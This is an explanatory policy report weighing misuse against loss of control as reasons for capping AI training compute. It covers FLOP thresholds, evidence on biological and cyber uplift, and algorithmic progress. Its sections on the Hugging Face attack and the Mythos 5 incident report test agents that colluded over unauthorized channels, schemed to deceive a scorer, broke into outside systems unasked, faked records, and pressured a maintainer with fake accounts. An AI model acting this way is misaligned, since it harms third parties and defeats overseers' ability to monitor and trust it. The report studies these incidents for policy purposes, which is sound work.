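# Misuse and loss of control as rationales for limiting AI training compute

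## What is a compute ceiling, and what are the two reasons given for one?

A compute ceiling is a rule that forbids any AI training run above a stated amount of computation. Advocates of an international ceiling give two reasons for it. The first is misuse, since people, above all terrorists and criminals, could deliberately do great harm with an AI system. The second is loss of control, when people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. The two reasons often appear together in speeches and bills, but they differ in who or what would cause the harm and at what stage of a model's development or use.

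### Training compute and the FLOP

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Developers train it by running data through it and adjusting the parameters so that its predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 FLOP is a one followed by 24 zeros.

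A total in FLOP is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law review article, compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of these chips for a week, or about 1,000 for a year, to reach 10^25 FLOP. A real run needs more chips or more time, because chips rarely work at full speed.

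For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, with just under 10^25 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used about 5 × 10^26, over fifty times as much, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run. Leading developers publish little about their training, so there may well have been larger ones. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a figure at the frontier soon falls well below it. The largest data center of late 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, more than 20 times a month, according to Lee (2025) in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

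The total depends partly on which stages of training are counted. Most published estimates include only pre-training, the long main run. Post-training, the further training that adapts a model afterwards, used to add very little. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning, its most common form, at around 1% of the pre-training figure. That share is rising, so a ceiling that ignored post-training would miss a growing part of the compute. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service.

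### Forbidding a run, or attaching duties to it

A reporting threshold is also set in FLOP, but a developer who crosses it may still train. Crossing it brings duties, such as notifying an authority, testing the model or accepting monitoring. As of December 2026, the compute figures in European and American law are all reporting thresholds, 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's statute. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California requires published safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closely modeled on California's law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Illinois has added yearly independent audits for large developers,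 according to KPMG.

The closest proposal to a ceiling is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would immediately pause work on systems trained on 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter from the department. This amounts to a temporary ceiling followed by licensing. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the threshold would be a rolling one that the department could adjust.

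The bill's permanent ban is a separate provision with no FLOP figure. It covers superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Sanders and Casar define it more broadly in their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity." Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The Democrats have since won a majority, and Wilkins reported in November that the bill was gaining support, but it was not clear that the party's moderates would vote for it.

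No international ceiling exists either, though the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has drafted an agreement that contains one. Governments are a long way from signing anything similar. In September 2026, President Trump rejected even a slowdown. The executive who had proposed it conceded that the United States and China might not manage a limit that each could verify, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026).

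Some proposals limit other quantities. Hardware rules cover the chips that someone owns or operates, whatever they are used for. Analysts usually count these chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is one Nvidia H100. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into research on more capable AI. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would gain about a year. These measures could accompany a ceiling on training runs, but they need different checks.

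### Why regulators count compute at all

Regulators care about what a model can do, and they count training compute because it roughly predicts that. Researchers have found patterns, called scaling laws, in which more training compute goes with lower "loss," the error in a model's predictions. Erben and colleagues show this pattern across 231 language models. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at practical tasks, so a developer who uses less compute to stay under a limit, with the same methods, ends up with a weaker model. A limit on benchmark scores would not guarantee this, since a developer might lower a score on purpose and lose little real ability.

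Another advantage of compute is that it can be estimated before training starts, which is necessary for a rule that forbids training. A developer can work out the compute of a planned run from the size of the model and the amount of data. Erben and colleagues think a company would typically know one to three weeks before the main run starts that it will cross a given threshold. Tests of dangerous abilities measure the risk more directly, but they require a model that is at least partly trained.

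Outsiders can also check compute without learning a company's secrets. A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking at the model or the data. Finally, the cost of training rises with compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run. A threshold that high exempts university groups and most small companies.

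The main weakness of a compute ceiling is that compute is a rough proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The risk from a given ability depends on how many people want to abuse it and how well society can defend itself. Post-training can improve a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, at a small fraction of the cost. Newer models also benefit from extra computation while answering, which a count of training operations doesn't include.

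Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that lower the compute needed for a given capability, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held, a developer under a fixed ceiling could after three years build a model that would have needed 16 times the permitted compute at the start.

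Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then determine which safeguards to require. This argument supports reporting thresholds, but it does not carry over easily to a ceiling, because a harmless model above the ceiling would never be trained and so could not be tested. Anyone arguing for a ceiling must also claim either that training the model and then testing it is itself too dangerous, or that the tests are not good enough to rely on. How plausible either claim is depends on which danger the ceiling is meant to prevent.

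### Two rationales, four questions

Official texts seldom separate misuse from loss of control. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which introduced the first compute threshold and which Trump later revoked, listed help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control together. According to CongressDocket's summary, a 2025 Senate bill counts both loss of control and weaponization by adversaries as an "adverse AI incident." Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar also spoke of banning systems with certain warning signs, including the capacity to help design biological weapons and the capacity to deceive humans.

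Four questions pull the two rationales apart.

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm? | People who intend it and use AI as a tool | The AI system itself, through misalignment: it pursues aims its developers did not intend |
| With which systems? | Any model that gives enough help with one harmful task, including older models | The most capable models, up to superintelligence |
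| At what stage? | Mostly after release, or after a theft | Possibly before release, inside the developer |
| Whom must the rule bind? | Everyone who could put such a model within an attacker's reach | The few organizations able to build the most capable systems, however good their intentions |

The row on stages has the largest consequences. An attacker needs access to a model, and a company that keeps the model on its own servers can refuse requests, screen customers and close accounts. It can't do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. So the fear of misuse supports rules about release and security at least as directly as it supports a limit on training. These precautions help little if the system itself causes harm while it is still in the laboratory. Sanders described this worry to Cappelletti as a superintelligence that "could act independently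 of human control." One way such a system could arise is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of it. A company could take this process far before it released anything.

The two reasons also differ in who would cause the harm. Discussions of misuse center on non-state actors, such as terrorist cells or criminal gangs. Few of them could pay for a large training run, so they would mostly rely on models that others had built. A ceiling against misuse therefore restrains developers who intend no harm, to keep their models from third parties who might. With loss of control, by contrast, the danger comes from the developers' own projects, and a government running such a project would have to restrain itself.

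### Cases that fit neither side neatly

Governments can also misuse AI, for surveillance or cyberattacks. This harm is deliberate, but the government responsible may be one of those that write and enforce the ceiling. A state that accepts a ceiling to keep dangerous AI from terrorists has little reason to apply it to its own military.

A small group might also use AI to seize power. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) lists the concentration of political control in the hands of wealthy people among the reasons for a slowdown. People intend the harm, as in misuse, but the case otherwise looks like loss of control. The plotters would probably want the most capable systems, and they might work inside the company that builds them, so they would not need a public release. The Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence covers systems able to overthrow the US government,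 whether or not a human gave the order.

An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, might break into another firm's computers without being told to, because that is the quickest way to finish its assignment. If engineers then shut it down, the incident is best treated as small-scale misalignment. Nobody misused the agent, and control was not fully lost, since the shutdown worked. The incident is evidence about how more capable systems might behave, though people can reasonably disagree about how strong that evidence is.

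### What the choice of rationale could change

The reason for a ceiling affects where it should be set. A ceiling meant to prevent misuse would have to be below the amount of training compute at which a model first gives an attacker serious help. One meant to prevent loss of control would have to be below the amount at which a system could escape correction. Many people assume that the misuse threshold is lower. Verification could also differ, because watching a handful of giant training runs is a different job from finding many smaller ones or following what a developer does with an unreleased model. Political support could differ too, since rival governments may more readily share a fear of terrorists than accept that their own leading laboratories are the danger. The reason also affects how long a ceiling is needed. Better defenses against attackers might make a misuse ceiling unnecessary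 at a given level, whereas a ceiling against loss of control would have to stay until researchers could show that they know how to control the systems above it.

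## Does dangerous misuse really become possible at lower compute than loss of control?

People who expect misuse to become possible first usually argue that it requires a less capable model. A would-be terrorist already has a goal, can act in the physical world, and perhaps has some money, so he may only need a model to supply the know-how for one difficult step. A system that escaped human control would have to plan and act on its own for a long time, obtain computers to run on, and stay ahead of people using their own AI tools to stop it. This takes more capability, and because capability rises roughly with training compute, it should also take more compute.

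Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects the dangers to arrive in roughly this order. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that serious cyber risks had arrived, that biological risks "may soon follow," and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind." He expects the gaps to be short, and his forecast is about when the risks will arrive rather than how much training compute they require.

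The argument depends on strong human oversight. If a company gives its AI agents wide access to its own computers and checks little of what they do, the agents have much less to overcome. The argument also depends on treating capability as a single quantity. A model might be excellent at hacking and poor at virology, and hacking is useful both to a criminal and to a system escaping its test environment.

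### Help with biological weapons

Developers began warning about misuse in 2025. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 said the company could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the level of biological capability it calls "High."

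"Cannot rule out" means only that the tests failed to show that the model was safe. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of Anthropic's tests, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans. A trial this small can detect only a large effect, and it did not test whether participants could make a weapon.

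Tests of knowledge gave more striking results. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), novices worked on computer-based biology problems. Those with access to language models did better than those with only the internet, and on some tasks better than experts.

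*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help people do laboratory work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructors or written procedures. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

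Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. The models often gave the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

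Skeptics can fairly take this as evidence that high test scores do not carry over to real attacks. The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, since participants did not have to find equipment, buy materials or avoid the police, and no safety classifier blocked their questions. The result also makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 provided a very large benefit.

However, it does not make a moderate benefit unlikely, because so few people finished the core tasks that a doubling of the success rate could easily have gone undetected. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, which might have led to more completions with more time. The models are now more than a year old, and the trial tested only novices. A trained biologist would be better at noticing a model's mistakes but would also need less help.

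Anthropic's later assessments give more weight to such people. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts whom a group would need to develop a new one. These are the company's own judgments, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that obliges it to restrict its product. (Some critics would answer that a reputation for powerful models is good for business.)

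It is also uncertain how much a given benefit to novices would raise the risk of an outbreak. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A 1.4-fold effect would presumably imply a much smaller increase.

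None of this evidence comes with a reliable FLOP figure. The nearest estimates are for models that anyone can download. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Hong and colleagues gave their participants the companies' best models, so their trial does not show whether models trained with that much compute would have helped the same amount.

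### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Specialized biology models are the clearest case of a possible danger at low compute. They learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to predict what a molecule does or to design a new one. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's 2025 DNA model, has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Its training took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each unit of data. xAI's Grok 4 used about 250 times as much compute as Evo 2.

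In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used the Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses cannot infect people, and Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. The experiment also needed a skilled team and a good laboratory. The result therefore shows that a fairly small model can help experts with a difficult design problem, but not that such a model would help a novice or could produce a human pathogen.

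For models trained mainly on biological sequences, dangerous misuse probably does become possible at lower compute than loss of control. A DNA model might one day help a skilled attacker, but it is hard to see how it could escape control, since it only completes and scores sequences. President Biden's 2023 order accordingly set a lower reporting threshold for these models. The premise is less clear for general models, because the same system may be able to help an attacker and to act on its own.

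### Cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because the model was skilled at hacking, Anthropic at first gave it only to selected companies and software developers, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Anthropic put it in an isolated environment with the code of a real program and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model then read the code, ran the program and experimented, and finished by reporting either a working attack or that it had found nothing.

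In one test, Mythos Preview had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, meaning code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it shouldn't. It succeeded 181 times, while the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a search that cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

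This last result matters for misuse because it suggests that the user no longer needs to be an expert. Cyberattacks are a better test of the premise than biology, since they require no laboratory skills and the model can carry out nearly every step. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for hacking. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a developer who wanted only a better programming assistant might produce it too.

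The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (UK AISI) reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved puzzles at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely, and it estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to do so. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

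AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside them, but that nobody could yet say how it would do against good defenses. Other skeptics doubted that the model was much of an advance, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on many tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

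Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence and finds the skeptics about half right. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits and clearly better at it than GPT-5.5. Some earlier comparisons used an unfinished version of the model or tests too easy to show the difference. The gain in finding flaws was less certain. Companies reported far more flaws that spring, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security startup AISLE has claimed that even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

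AISLE's claim matters for a compute ceiling because, if it is right, part of what an attacker needs was already available at much lower compute, and the recent advance lies mainly in turning flaws into attacks. The training compute of Mythos Preview is not public.

Other models soon caught up. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help. In September, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the level and released the model widely with safeguards.

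### The attack on Hugging Face

The most important evidence on loss of control also involves hacking. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked for the attack. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and written reasoning, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

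OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret string. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some received unsolvable tasks by mistake and began to look for ways to cheat. All the agents installed software through the same internal service, and on July 8 one of them began using it to leave messages for the others. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

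The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained this way, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to deceive it. Some looked for other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scoring worked. On July 11 one agent discovered that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data, and by the afternoon agents were running their own code on those servers. About 700 agents took part. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

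The damage was small, but some of the details are more worrying. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% joined the attack, although their reasoning showed they knew it was unethical and outside their task. Some sacrificed their own chance of success to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had faked commands, so the record showed one action while the computer carried out another.

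Agents can therefore get around the barriers between them, organize in large numbers, attack an outside company without instructions and falsify the evidence. A system that escaped human control would need all of these abilities. In this report's terms, the incident was misalignment on a large scale and with a real victim, but it was not a catastrophic loss of control or close to one. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and METR found that when they discussed tampering with records, they meant to fool the scorer, not people. They never found a general way to do so. A large share of the runs ended on July 12, though METR could not establish why, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

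METR's agreement with OpenAI also left out two questions that matter a great deal for the larger danger: whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, and how their training had produced this behavior. The investigation covered only part of the episode. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into parts of OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

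A skeptic can object that the test strongly encouraged this behavior. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and a score was their only goal. An agent may also think that nothing in a test is real. UK AISI faced this question after an incident in its own tests the same month, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person in charge to accept it. The attempt caused no harm outside the test.

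Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behavior in models from other companies. They recommend that testers count such behavior as evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes it is in a test can do as much damage as one that disregards harm to real people. But these findings fall far short of showing that a model would resist correction across many settings and succeed.

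The incidents have made developers and governments somewhat more worried. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. In December, UK AISI wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that alignment "is not solved."

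### Early signs at similar scale, catastrophe at an unknown one

Early signs of the two dangers have appeared at similar levels of training compute. In the simplest example, both appeared in the same model, Mythos 5. Anthropic judged in June that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and in July the model attacked a stranger's software project on its own initiative.

For other models, the difference in training compute can only be guessed from dates. Mythos Preview was announced three months before the Hugging Face attack. Training compute has grown fivefold a year in recent years, so it would rise by about half in that time. Counting instead from the biology warnings of mid-2025, thirteen months before the attack, it would rise about sixfold. These figures are rough because individual models can be well above or below the trend.

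Even a factor of six would probably overstate the gap, because the sign of misuse is weaker than the sign of loss of control. The warnings of 2025 meant that companies could not prove their models harmless, whereas the Hugging Face attack was an actual break-in. The public evidence does not yet meet an equally demanding standard for misuse, such as a trial in which AI clearly enabled novices to complete the laboratory work. For hacking there may be no gap, because a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws for a criminal can also use them to leave its own test environment.

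Estimating how much compute a catastrophe would take is much harder. MIRI, which wants a strict ceiling, admits that "nobody knows" how many FLOP are needed for superintelligence or any other important dangerous capability. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but there is no reliable way to turn that into a prediction about whether the model could help make bioweapons or escape human control. The laws also hold only for fixed methods and data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case a smooth trend in compute would give little warning.

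There may not even be a fixed amount of compute at which either risk begins. Whether a model enables a catastrophic cyberattack depends on how quickly people repair their software, and Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Vaccines and the screening of DNA orders could similarly help defend against biological attacks. The compute at which a system could escape control also depends on how closely people watch it and how much access they have given it.

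Catastrophic misuse may still turn out to be possible at lower compute than catastrophic loss of control. Permanently taking control away from humanity looks harder than releasing a pathogen with a model's help, and biology models trained on about 10^24 FLOP show that at least one kind of useful help takes little compute. But this is a judgment about plausibility, and no measurement yet supports a particular gap in FLOP between the two dangers.

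### Number of actors and severity

The two dangers differ more clearly in how many people could cause them. Anyone with access to a sufficiently helpful model could misuse it, so the total risk depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. If 100 people a year attempted some kind of attack and each had a 1% chance of success, an average of one attack a year would succeed. A model that made each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed would raise this average to 1.4, and one that also persuaded another 100 people to try would raise it to 2.8. So a modest benefit to novices could matter even if nearly all of them failed.

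For now, the risk of losing control of AI depends far more on the care taken by the perhaps ten companies and governments that can build the most capable systems than on the intentions of millions of users. That number of organizations could grow as training becomes cheaper or if someone steals or publishes a model.

The possible harm differs too. Amodei writes of biological weapons that could threaten millions of people, and of AI misbehavior that in extreme cases could threaten humanity. The harms overlap somewhat, since an engineered pandemic might be worse than many failures of control, and the Hugging Face attack did less damage than an ordinary criminal hack often does. But governments could still withdraw the model, repair the weakness and prepare for the next attempt after even a terrible terrorist attack, which they could not do after a full loss of control.

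## Where would the fear of misuse put the ceiling?

A ceiling meant to prevent misuse has to be below the smallest training run that could produce a model capable of seriously helping an attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to plan cyberattacks well, 10^25 to guide someone through a biological attack, and only 10^23 to redesign a virus if trained only on genetic data. A single ceiling for all models would then have to be below 10^23, because an attacker needs only one way of doing harm. The ceiling also depends on how much compute the most efficient developer needs. If one company needs 10^26 FLOP to give a model a dangerous skill and another needs 10^25, the ceiling has to be below 10^25 to prevent both from doing so.

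The ceiling also needs a margin for post-training. Heim and Koessler cite gains equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might gain a skill that would take 10^26 FLOP from the main run alone. Developers can also reduce the compute a model needs through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute. A ceiling that counted only the small model's own operations would miss most of the computation behind it.

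### The American and European figures

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a lower reporting threshold for some specialized models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations for general models and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA or proteins. A company that exceeded either threshold had to tell the government about the training, explain how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share its safety test results. These requirements ended with the order in January 2025.

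The biology threshold covered models that the general one would have missed. ESM3 and Evo 2, the protein and DNA models described earlier, took about 10 and 20 times as much compute as the biology threshold, but only a hundredth and a fiftieth of the general one. Some biology models need far less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the biology threshold of 10^23. They think that a specialized model able to predict how viral proteins interact with a host could significantly help with a biological weapon and might not need much compute either. They still expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models.

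Governments that turned these figures into ceilings would have to keep them separate. A single ceiling at 10^23 FLOP would have ruled out GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10^23, and every leading chatbot since. With two ceilings, a developer could avoid the lower one, which would cover only models trained mainly on biological data, by adding ordinary text to a genetic dataset until biology made up less than half of it. It might be better to keep the most dangerous data out of training, as Evo 2's developers did voluntarily, although someone who has the model could train it further on the missing data.

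The EU's AI Act has a single threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the former American threshold for general models. A model that handles only DNA isn't covered. The Act also counts more of the computation than the American rule did. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. This partly closes the distillation loophole, because the computation a large model uses to produce examples counts toward the small model's total.

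Neither figure was based on measurements of what attackers could do with a model. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold was just below the best model of 2023, while the American threshold of 10^26 was above every known model. These figures are reasonable for reporting, because regulators mainly want to hear about the newest systems, and a threshold that is too low only creates some extra paperwork. A ceiling has to be more accurate, because it blocks useful models if it is too low and fails to prevent the harm if it is too high. Someone who wants a ceiling against misuse therefore can't simply take either figure from existing law.

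### Why the level has to keep falling

Algorithmic progress steadily lowers the compute that a given skill requires. If a skill takes C FLOP today and that amount falls by a factor of g each year, it will take C/g^t FLOP after t years. A tenfold drop takes 1/log₁₀(g) years. The table shows how soon smaller training runs would be enough for a skill that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly reduction (g) | 10^25 is enough after | 10^24 is enough after | 10^23 is enough after |
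|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A ceiling fixed at 10^25 FLOP would keep this skill out of lawful models for about two years at the slowest of these rates and seven months at the fastest. To work for longer, the ceiling would also have to fall g-fold a year. A fixed number like the one in the American order goes out of date quickly. A skill that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10^24 now if the requirement had shrunk threefold a year, and about 8 × 10^22 if it had shrunk tenfold.

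A falling ceiling also affects more people. Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run implies about $700,000 for 10^24 and $70,000 for 10^23, so a rule that began as a limit on a few rich companies would eventually cover startups and university departments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar also grows about 1.3-fold a year as chips get cheaper, in addition to the gains from better algorithms. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that limits on compute would probably stop working altogether if people could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

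Heim and Koessler note, however, that regulators should raise a threshold if models above it turn out to pose little risk. Better defenses could also offset part of the fall in the ceiling, but nobody has a formula for how much.

### How fast is the requirement shrinking?

The most cited estimate, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that covered only pre-training, in models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also relies on a 2024 study for its range of two- to sixfold.

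Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability and finds that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. Among the models with the best algorithms, the figure is about ninefold, with estimates from 3 to 40. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the reduction more directly. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. The median line gives a 16-fold reduction a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgment gives 60-fold. In February 2026 Ho, now writing for Epoch AI, gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

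MIRI's estimate is of what it calls catch-up progress, which is how fast later developers can reproduce an existing ability with less compute. This is the right thing to measure for a misuse ceiling. However, some of that speed probably comes from distillation, because a developer can learn from the model it is trying to match. If a ceiling kept the large model from being trained, followers couldn't learn from it and might progress more slowly.

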